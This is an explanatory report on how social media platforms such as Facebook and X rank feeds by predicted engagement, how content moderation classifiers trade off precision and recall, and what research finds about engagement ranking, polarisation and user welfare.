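# Engagement optimisation, safety and inclusion in the design of social media platforms

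## How platforms earn money, choose posts and enforce rules

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok let people publish posts, follow other accounts and scroll through a feed, a list of posts that the platform selects and puts in order. Most charge users nothing and earn their money from advertisers, which gives them a commercial reason to keep people looking at the screen. Platforms record users' clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent, which the industry calls engagement. Optimising for engagement means adjusting the product, especially the feed, to increase it.

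Optimising for engagement can conflict with safety and inclusion. Safety here means protection from harm that people suffer through a platform, such as incitement to violence, sexual exploitation, or use so compulsive that they lose sleep. Inclusion means that people of every language, region and social group get comparable protection and a comparable chance to be heard.

### How attention becomes revenue

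Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, or about 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The apps had 3.64 billion daily users in September, so Meta earned an average of roughly $17 in advertising per daily user over the quarter, though the amount differs greatly between rich and poor markets.

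Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. For the second quarter, Meta (2026) reported 14% more ads shown than a year earlier and a 12% higher price per ad. Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 27% growth in advertising revenue. The number of daily users rose by only 3%, so Meta was showing each person about 11% more ads. A platform can do that by placing ads closer together in the feed, which irritates people, or by getting them to stay longer. Engagement also helps raise the price, because every click and pause is data about what a person responds to, and advertisers pay more for ads that reach the right people.

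Revenue is a poor guide for an engineer choosing between two versions of a feed, because one small change rarely affects advertising sales enough to measure. Platforms record billions of clicks and minutes of use within hours, so teams compare versions with an A/B test, which gives a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. In a case about harm to children, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cited testimony from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, who had found that very short-term experiments were the common practice at Meta (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Such experiments favour measures that change within a few days over those that take a year to change, such as trust.

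Platforms have changed the kind of engagement they favour. Early systems relied on clicks, and publishers responded with headlines that promised more than the page delivered. In 2012 YouTube turned to watch time, reasoning that people abandon a video that disappoints them. In 2018 Facebook shifted its main feed towards comments, reshares and reactions, which it combined in a weighted count called Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI). Each change addressed a real defect in the previous measure, but all of these measures count behaviour.

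### The path of a post

Ranking determines which posts each person sees and in what order. Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break the platform's rules and removing, labelling or demoting them. Suppose a member of a neighbourhood Facebook group uploads a photograph of a street fight, with an angry caption that blames a local minority.

Moderation software can examine the post before anyone reports it. If the photograph closely matches one that Meta has already removed, the software can act at once. Otherwise, the post goes to classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a post belongs to a category such as hate speech. According to Meta (2022), a separate enforcement system uses this estimate to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Suppose the hate-speech classifier estimates a 60% chance of a violation, which is too low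 for automatic deletion but high enough to warrant some action.

The post then joins a queue, which Meta orders by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so a borderline post in a quiet group may wait behind many others. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, when context matters, the company sends the post to people with the right subject and language expertise, who can pass it on to specialists. For example, a word that some speakers use as a slur can be used with pride by others. The reviewers' decisions become training data for the classifier, so the classifier also has little to learn from in languages with few reviewers.

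People do less of this reviewing than they used to. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that software handled about half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and that the company expected this share to grow by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes how newer AI systems take over in phases, once they consistently outperform the existing process in tests. Meta says these systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. People still write the rules and make the most consequential decisions, such as those on final appeals over disabled accounts.

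A platform may demote a post instead of removing it, which means ranking it lower so that fewer people see it. Demotion makes moderation part of ranking, because the platform uses a prediction of whether the post breaks the rules to help order the feed.

Now another member of the group opens the app. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, sets out what happens next:

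1. The system gathers every available post from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those already flagged for breaking the rules. In 2021 Facebook put the number of candidates at more than a thousand per person.
2. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. At this stage the system also reduces the distribution of problematic posts.
3. Larger models predict how this particular user will respond to each remaining post, for instance by scrolling past it or opening it in full screen.
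4. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score for each post and sorts by it, with some adjustment so that the user does not get several videos in a row.

Adam Mosseri, then head of the feed, gave much the same outline in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018). After sorting the posts, Facebook mixes in recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow, then adds the ads. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Facebook does not recommend posts that violate a separate, stricter set of guidelines, so a post can be allowed to stay up but not be recommended to people who don't follow the account.

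The two systems have opposite effects on the street-fight post. Its angry caption is likely to draw comments, which raises its score, while the hate-speech prediction lowers it. The post may appear at the top of one neighbour's feed but never in another's. If a reviewer removes it two days later, many of the people who would ever have seen it will already have done so.

Meta uses more than 100 prediction models for this feed, and predictions of engagement appear to carry most of the weight. The group of predictions that Meta says it tends to use most often consists largely of clicks, reactions, shares and viewing time. Meta also surveys people on whether a post was worth their time and trains a model to predict the answer, but this prediction is in the next group down. Users can switch to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without using predictions.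 The New Mexico court found that Meta optimises its recommendation algorithms to maximise engagement and time spent, and added that the company could design them otherwise.

### Precision and recall

Classifiers flag some harmless posts and miss some that break the rules, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose people upload 1,000 posts, 20 of which are hate speech, and a classifier flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. If the platform removes everything flagged, it takes down ten harmless posts (over-enforcement) and leaves up five hateful ones (under-enforcement). Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this classifier labels 98.5% of the posts correctly, while one that never flagged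 anything would still label 98% correctly.

The company can move the threshold at which the classifier flags a post. With invented but plausible numbers for the same 1,000 posts:

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% | 1 | 11 |
| Middle | 25 | 15 | 60% | 75% | 10 | 5 |
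| Loose | 60 | 19 | 32% | 95% | 41 | 1 |

No threshold removes both kinds of error. A better classifier can reduce both, but training one generally takes more and better examples of the language in question.

Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that, for most categories, the company's technology finds more than 90% of content before any user reports it. That is a share of the content Meta acted on, so it does not measure recall. At the strict threshold in the table, if a user reports one of the 11 missed posts and a reviewer removes it, the platform has acted on 11 posts and found 10 of them itself. Its rate is then 91%, although half of the hateful posts are still up. To estimate recall, someone has to check a sample of the posts that nobody flagged.

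Averages can also hide which users are most affected by errors. In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the newer AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed (Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since Meta's figures are averages and the employees were describing particular cases and languages.

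A company can enforce its rules too little in some places and too much in others at the same time. Michigan Public's *The Facebook Papers* cites Associated Press reporting that gaps in Facebook's moderation let inflammatory language flourish in Afghanistan and Myanmar, while in Syria and the Palestinian territories the company suppressed ordinary speech with blanket bans on common words.

### The evidence and the dispute

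The Facebook Papers are thousands of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Congress received redacted copies, which news organisations then reviewed. The documents include research findings, audits of the company's own practices and employees' arguments on internal message boards. Haugen alleges they prove that Facebook's leaders repeatedly and knowingly put the company's image and profits ahead of the public good.

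These documents, and the exhibits from later lawsuits, are the main reason so much of the evidence on this subject concerns Meta. But Haugen chose what to copy, the collection ends in 2021, and a researcher's slide is a poor guide to what executives eventually decided. Outsiders have also seen less from inside rival companies, some of which are more popular with young people. The New Mexico court cited a 2024 Pew survey in which 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, against 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The court held that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share responsibility for the harms it attributed to social media. With less evidence from these companies, outsiders often cannot tell whether a finding about Meta applies to the whole industry or only to Meta.

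Meta also pursues more than one aim. It offers engagement to advertisers and investors, presents itself in statements about elections as a guardian of public debate, with fact-checkers and voting information, and speaks of wellbeing to users and parents. Mark Zuckerberg also gave wellbeing as his reason for the 2018 change to the feed. These aims conflict, and different teams are responsible for them. When Instagram tested hiding like counts on posts, the change did not improve teenagers' experience. The company launched it anyway, after an internal discussion noted that press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Engagement usually prevailed in the decisions that the leaked documents cover. But in 2023 Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, announced that Meta's new app Threads would do nothing to encourage politics and hard news, saying that any extra engagement or revenue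 was not worth the scrutiny and negativity.

Critics such as Haugen argue that the pursuit of profit leads companies to build harmful products and leave them unchanged even after their own staff have documented the harm. The companies reply that unsafe products hurt their business, because users leave and advertisers do not want their brands beside hateful posts. Facebook responded to the leak by saying that it had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security and reviewed content in over 70 languages. The New Mexico court ruled against Meta but also found that social media helps people keep up with friends and family, and gives members of marginalised groups communities that they may lack offline.

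Meta's warnings to its investors suggest that safety measures can both protect and reduce its revenue. The company says that concerns about safety and wellbeing could reduce use of its products, and that objectionable content could drive advertisers away. It also warns that enforcing its own advertising policies could reduce revenue, and that engagement may suffer if it favours long-term projects over near-term growth. Legal claims over harm can also be expensive. Xinhua reported that Meta's operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter of 2026, largely because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general over teenage mental health.

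The companies' argument is strongest when the people harmed are valuable customers who can leave, and do so soon enough for the company to link their departure to a design choice. It is much weaker when a post harms someone who has never used the app, or when the users at risk live in a country that brings in little advertising revenue.

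## How an engagement-ranked feed scores a post

Most platforms order the feed by a score based mainly on predicted engagement, as El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) note in *BONSAI*, a paper on feeds that users build for themselves. The clearest public example is X, formerly Twitter, which in August 2026 published the working code behind its main feed, For You, along with the numbers the company uses to tune it. Outsiders know about Facebook's numbers mostly from leaked documents.

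### From thousands of candidates to one number

X first gathers candidate posts. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others search the rest of the platform for posts that might suit the user. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), the system then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words.

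Next, a model called Phoenix makes about 60 separate predictions for each remaining post. It estimates how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, and also how likely the user is to mute, block or report. A simple formula turns these into one number:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

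In the August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. If Phoenix estimates a 10% chance that a user will like a post and a 2% chance that they will reply, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the reply adds 0.10. The model learns to estimate the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would double every score.

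A report has a weight of −234, which the formula applies to the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not to the number of reports the post has already received. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. Antipov writes that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Many readers of the code misunderstood the weights, and posts circulated claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct this.

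These penalties improve safety less than their size suggests, because they depend on the viewer. A post that demeans a minority loses many points for a user who would probably report it, but almost none for a user who agrees with it. The formula can therefore hide the post from members of the minority while still showing it to people who might act on it.

X makes several adjustments after adding up the terms. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. When one author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X scales the score to a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a positive total.

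The system then picks 50 posts and passes them to a separate set of safety rules, which can allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it. About 35 reach the screen. The rules use labels such as spam, hate speech and graphic violence, and are stricter for posts from strangers. According to JOPR, X skips 26 checks when the user follows the author. Some of these rely on classifiers with high recall and many false alarms, which X tolerates when recommending a stranger's post but not when the user has chosen to follow the author. An author can therefore lose nearly all new viewers and still reach followers.

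### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) is the best-documented case of a company resetting its weights. Mosseri's announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), said Facebook would predict which posts would spark conversations and give them priority in the feed. Three years later, Hagey and Horwitz reported the formula from internal documents in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook had assigned points to these interactions and organised the feed to produce as many points as possible.

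A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. An internal note obtained by CNN, whose report KVIA carried, defined "significant" as at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. An RSVP to an event earned 15 points according to CNN and 30 according to the *Journal*.

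Facebook then multiplied the total according to how close the two people were, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This favoured friends, but a comment could count as significant whatever its tone, so a five-word insult between strangers was worth 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a like.

The *Washington Post* reported from the leaked documents that Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five likes to four later in 2018, and that by September 2020 an angry emoji had a weight of zero. All of these figures are historical, and Meta does not publish its current weights.

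Facebook's ranking also included a term called downstream MSI, which raised a post's position if the system calculated that people were likely to comment on the post or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. If a user has a 3% chance of resharing a post, and each reshare would probably draw another 100 points from that user's friends and their friends, the post gains 3 points in this user's feed, as much as it would from three certain likes. A post can therefore rank high in someone's feed mainly because of how other people are likely to react to it.

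Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In early tests, weakening downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to other topics if it would reduce engagement.

### A calm post and a divisive one

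In the earlier example of the neighbourhood group, one member posted the street-fight photograph with a caption blaming a minority. Another member has posted a picture of the newly repaired playground. The table gives invented probabilities for one user and the resulting points. Both posts are in the same group, so the multiplier for closeness would not change their order.

| Action | Points per action | Playground: probability | Playground: points | Street fight: probability | Street fight: points |
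|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Long comment, low weight | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 6% | 0.06 |
| **Score with the low comment weight** | | | **0.66** | | **0.51** |
| Long comment, 2018 weight | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 6% | 1.80 |
| **Score with the 2018 comment weight** | | | **0.95** | | **2.25** |

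When a comment is worth the same as a like, the playground post ranks first. The street fight post overtakes it once a comment is worth more than 4 points, and at 30 points it has more than twice the playground post's score. If angry posts draw more comments, deciding that comments are much more valuable than likes is enough to produce this result, even if nobody at the company prefers angry posts.

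Suppose a hate-speech classifier flags the street-fight post and the platform halves its score. The new score, 1.13, is still higher than the playground post's 0.95. The platform would have to cut the original score by more than 58% to rank the street-fight post below the playground post.

Downstream MSI makes demotion even harder. If each reshare of the street fight would draw another 100 points and each reshare of the playground 20, the scores become 5.25 and 1.15. A 60% cut would have been enough without downstream MSI, but now it leaves the street fight at 2.10, still well above the playground. The platform would have to cut the street fight's score by more than 78% to rank it below the playground.

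Real gaps between scores could be far larger. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the *Post*'s reporting, the average post scored a few hundred points but some reached a billion or more. Cutting a billion-point score by 99% leaves ten million points, still far above the average. A percentage cut therefore works on posts that are only slightly ahead but fails on the most viral ones, where a mistake reaches the most people. A platform can avoid this by capping a flagged post's score or ranking it below all others, as X does with posts whose predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones. But then a harmless post that the classifier flags by mistake loses nearly all its audience.

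### What X changed between 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published ranking weights in 2023. The 2023 figures below come mainly from Social Media Today, and the 2026 figures from the list in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
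| Copying the link to share it | Not listed | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | Not listed | 0.004 |

Sources disagree about one of the older figures. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist quoted in NYU CSMaP's early analysis of the release, put the value of a reply at 27 reposts, twice the number in the table. Platforms often adjust these weights, so Twitter may have changed this one between the two readings.

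On either reading, replies have lost much of their advantage. If we leave out emoji reactions and treat a long comment as a reply, the probabilities from the neighbourhood example and the table's 2023 weights give the playground a score of 0.35 and the street fight 0.87. With the August 2026 weights, the scores are 0.26 and 0.36. The divisive post still ranks higher, but by a much smaller margin. "Not interested" has a weight of −43.2, so a 0.3% chance that this user would tap it on the divisive post lowers that post's score by 0.13 and puts the playground first.

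X also added a bonus for friends. When two users follow each other, a predicted reply by one to an original post by the other now has a weight of 20 instead of 5. If the playground picture comes from such a friend and the street fight from a stranger, the scores are 0.41 and 0.27, so the playground picture ranks higher. If friends posted both, the scores are 0.41 and 1.26, and the street fight ranks higher. Among friends' posts, the bonus helps the argumentative ones most.

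X has also changed how it treats passive attention. In 2023, it apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this, because people stare at material they would never choose to share. The 2026 formula includes the number of seconds a user is predicted to spend on a post, but at a low weight. A predicted 125 seconds adds as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

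Publishing the weights reveals only part of how the system behaves, because much of its behaviour depends on the probabilities. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes a version, released by X in January 2026, that replaced hand-designed features with a model based on xAI's Grok. Any bias now lies mostly in what that model has learned from past engagement, which is hard to find by reading code, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argued. Commenters on Slashdot also objected that outsiders can't confirm that the live feed runs the published version.

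The August figures may already be out of date. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, reports that on 20 October 2026 Musk announced two more changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

### How publishers and models adapt

The two-post example treats the supply of posts as fixed, but people who depend on a feed for their audience learn which posts it ranks highly. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Articles about self-care and animals had trouble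 reaching readers. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a business interest in complaining. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and Facebook's change was designed to show people less from publishers. But Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint in a memo, and its researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. The researchers wrote in an internal report in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Complaints also came from Taiwan and India.

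Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone, and the report includes no test of what they would have posted under the old ranking. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair response to the charge that the algorithm is to blame for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that people who post for a living changed what they made after Facebook changed what it rewarded. The Polish estimate is direct testimony to that change from people with access to their own figures.

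Publishing the weights can speed up this kind of adaptation. Within days of X's August release, Foreground Digital advised its readers to write posts that people would forward and to avoid getting muted.

The models also learn from users' responses to posts that earlier versions of the system selected. Suppose a user writes furious replies to several posts about immigration. Those replies enter the training data, and the model raises its estimate that this user will reply to similar posts. If the estimate goes from 6% to 8%, a similar post's score rises by 0.10 under X's August weights, as much as it would from a 20-percentage-point rise in the estimated chance of a like. The user then sees more such posts and has more occasions to reply, and each new reply is further evidence for the higher estimate.

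A post that the feed never shows leaves no evidence that anyone would have liked it. X partly corrects for this with a system that can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around 15th or 16th place in the feed.

Publishers and ranking models can reinforce each other. When publishers produce more divisive posts, users have more to argue under, and the next version of the model learns from those arguments.

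*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) found signs of the loop in the feeds of 715 American users, where X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values. Replies made up less than 7% of these users' interactions but counted for much more than likes in the ranking. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that this was no longer true. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same, and that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts written to provoke. X introduced the bonus for friends' posts as a remedy in July 2026, and Bier said it had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

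## Why engagement is a flawed measure of what users value

A user who keeps getting posts that provoke furious replies may want those posts, since some people enjoy an argument. But the same user might say, if asked, that they would have had a better evening without them.

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Neither is fully reliable. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one author ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", a nearly four-hour film, as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The order overstated how much the author wanted to watch the film that week. A log of what the author watched instead would probably have overstated the appeal of lighter films.

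Platforms cannot measure what users value, so they use engagement as a proxy. Proxies tend to fail once people optimise for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. One reason is selection. If posts draw engagement partly because people value them and partly because they are hard to ignore, a feed that picks the highest-scoring posts out of thousands will favour those that are unusually hard to ignore. Another reason is that people adapt to the proxy, as publishers did when they wrote misleading headlines for click-based feeds.

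Selecting posts by engagement can still capture much of what users value. Suppose engagement is the sum of a post's value to the user and how hard it is to ignore, and that these two vary independently and by equal amounts, each following a bell curve. Picking the post with the most engagement then delivers, on average, about 70% of the gain in value that a perfect measure would. The loss is greater if being hard to ignore itself harms the user.

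### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how engagement can misrepresent what users value. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

In the model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. Each item it wants to see brings an average value *v*, but every item takes time the user could have spent on something else worth *W*. After each item the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items.

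The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p* the item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user therefore sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which cost time and bring nothing. This gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

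Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the feed more tempting and changes nothing else.

| Chance that an item hooks the user | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
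| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

In the last row, a session would last 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the reflective self never opens the app. If a platform raised temptation step by step, sessions would lengthen by half before the user quit. Engagement would be highest just before the user quit, when they gained nothing from the app.

The platform could also have reached 13 items by making the feed more interesting. If *q* rises to about 0.92 and nothing hooks the impulsive self, the user wants all 13 items and welfare rises to 6.5, compared with 2 in the third row, where the session is just as long. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of the two changes it has made.

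In this model, some temptation can raise welfare if more tempting items are also more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* increases to 50%, where sessions last 11 items, and falls after that. A platform that maximises session length will keep raising *p* until sessions last nearly 19 items, by which point welfare has fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the best feed for the user for only two reasons. Either the engaging feed is more tempting, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

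Engagement is a flawed measure even for a platform that wants its users to be happy, so the problem would remain if a company stopped caring about advertising. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed on a user's behalf would have the same problem if it learned only from clicks.

The model makes two large assumptions. First, it counts the reflective self's judgement as the user's true interest, and someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is well spent may object. Second, it optimistically assumes that users correctly foresee how long they will get stuck. In the last row of the table, a user who underestimates this would keep opening the app even though it leaves them worse off.

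### When the most active users rank the news for everyone

Ranking by engagement could do harm even if no user regretted a session, because one person's likes and shares affect what other people see. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform that ranks news articles by popularity. Readers want to learn the answer to a factual question, such as what a vaccine's net benefit is. Their views and the articles both scatter around the truth in a bell curve, so most are moderate and roughly right.

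Readers are more likely to click on articles near the top of the list, and most prefer articles from their own side. After reading an article, they may "highlight" it (like or share it), but only if it is close to their own view. The crucial assumption is that readers with more extreme views are more likely to highlight anything. To support this, the paper cites data on more than 10 million American Facebook users. Their shares of political news clustered at the two ends of the spectrum, while their shares of sport and entertainment did not.

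A click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a highlight, such as a share, adds extra points set by the platform. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 moderates read a moderate article and 5% of them share it, while 200 people with strong views read an extreme one and 40% of them share it. The moderate article has 800 clicks and 40 shares, and the extreme one has 200 clicks and 80 shares. If only clicks count, the moderate article is far ahead. If each share adds more than 15 points, the extreme article goes to the top of the list, where the 800 moderates will see it first. Some of them will click on it because of its position, which makes it more popular still.

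Germano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, giving highlights more weight increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. They measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the articles people click on, and polarisation as the gap between what the two sides click on. In their simulation, raising the extra weight from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Nobody in the model tries to mislead anyone, and the supply of articles is balanced.

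The result reverses if people of all views are equally likely to highlight what they read. Moderates then outnumber everyone else in shares as well as clicks, and giving shares extra weight draws attention towards the truth. The paper suggests this may describe restaurant reviews, or practical advice early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before the subject became political. The misinformation result also depends on the assumption that views centre on the truth. If most people are wrong about something, a post far from the average view may be accurate.

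#### Surveys around Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's switch to Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) in January 2018 was the kind of change the model describes. Germano and colleagues looked for its effects in surveys by comparing how opinions changed among people who were exposed to Facebook and people who were not.

The Italian analysis used 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, that share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. The difference appeared about three months after the change. Hostility between supporters of different parties also grew more among these internet users. The paper's text gives this effect as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but the estimates in its table imply about 0.12,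 which is small.

The American data are more direct because the survey asked people which platforms they used. Across 11,234 responses from 2016 to 2019, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative started at 19%. It rose 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, depending on the statistical controls.

These results fit the model but are weak evidence for it. The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The estimates grew when the researchers left out January to March, but a campaign's effects can outlast it. The comparisons also cannot fully separate people changing their minds from moderates leaving Facebook.

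#### Two experiments with ranked news

Two of the three researchers who developed the model then joined a team that tested it on people. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online and showed them lists of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions from left to right. The events concerned gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change. Participants chose one article to read, then reported whether they would like it, share it, both or neither.

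The first experiment, which showed 432 people lists of articles in random order, tested the model's assumptions about behaviour. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. People chose articles that matched their own views 1.5 to 2 times as often as chance would predict. About half of the participants with views at either extreme said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the others. All three patterns match the model, although participants' views on these topics leaned towards the extremes and did not form a bell curve.

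In the second experiment, each person's choices changed the list that the next person saw. The researchers assigned 1,534 people to 24 separate lists, each receiving about 253 choices. Half of the lists were neutral, meaning that everyone contributed to the same ranking and only clicks counted. The other half rewarded engagement heavily, with 100 extra points for a like or share, and gave the left, centre and right separate rankings, each based only on that group's choices.

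Under the second system, people on the left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist ones. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 in the neutral lists and 3.2 in the lists for right-leaning users. The average extremity of the articles people chose rose significantly on every topic except climate change, and the gap between left and right grew on every topic except gender policies.

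The experiment changed both personalisation and the reward for engagement, so it cannot isolate the effect of rewarding engagement. In the team's simulations, personalisation had the larger effect. The separate rankings also meant that extreme users could influence only moderates on their own side, and centrists' choices did not change significantly. The experiment therefore did not test the model's prediction that a vocal minority can shape what everyone sees.

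Another weakness is that each click affects later ones, so clicks on the same list are not statistically independent. The differences remained significant when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three lists for each topic and system were too few to compare whole lists. The experiment measured what people chose to read, which may or may not change what they believe.

### What a short test misses

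A company could in principle discover that it had made its feed too tempting, because users would eventually leave, but this effect is slow to appear. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which gathers the experience of people who test ranking changes in industry, reports that changes to social media ranking affect the number of daily users with a half-life of about a month, meaning that the platform sees about half of the eventual effect after a month.

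If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a one-week test measures about 15% of it. Suppose a change immediately makes each user spend 1% more time on the app but eventually drives away 2% of daily users. After a week, 0.3% of users have left and total time is up by 0.7%, so the change looks like a success. The gain disappears after a month, and in the long run total time is down by 1%. A team that decides after one or two weeks will launch the change, and may launch several more before the loss is visible, when it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

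Practitioners disagree about how often delayed effects lead to wrong decisions. Most participants in *Evaluating for the long term* agreed that people react unusually to anything new in the first few days, which alters the size of a result but usually not its direction. One platform discards the first days of data, while some participants thought novelty rarely changed a decision. The document also cites an earlier industry paper, which found that signals of a post's quality are associated with lower predicted engagement but can increase long-term retention (the share of users who keep coming back). In such cases, short and long tests would favour different feeds.

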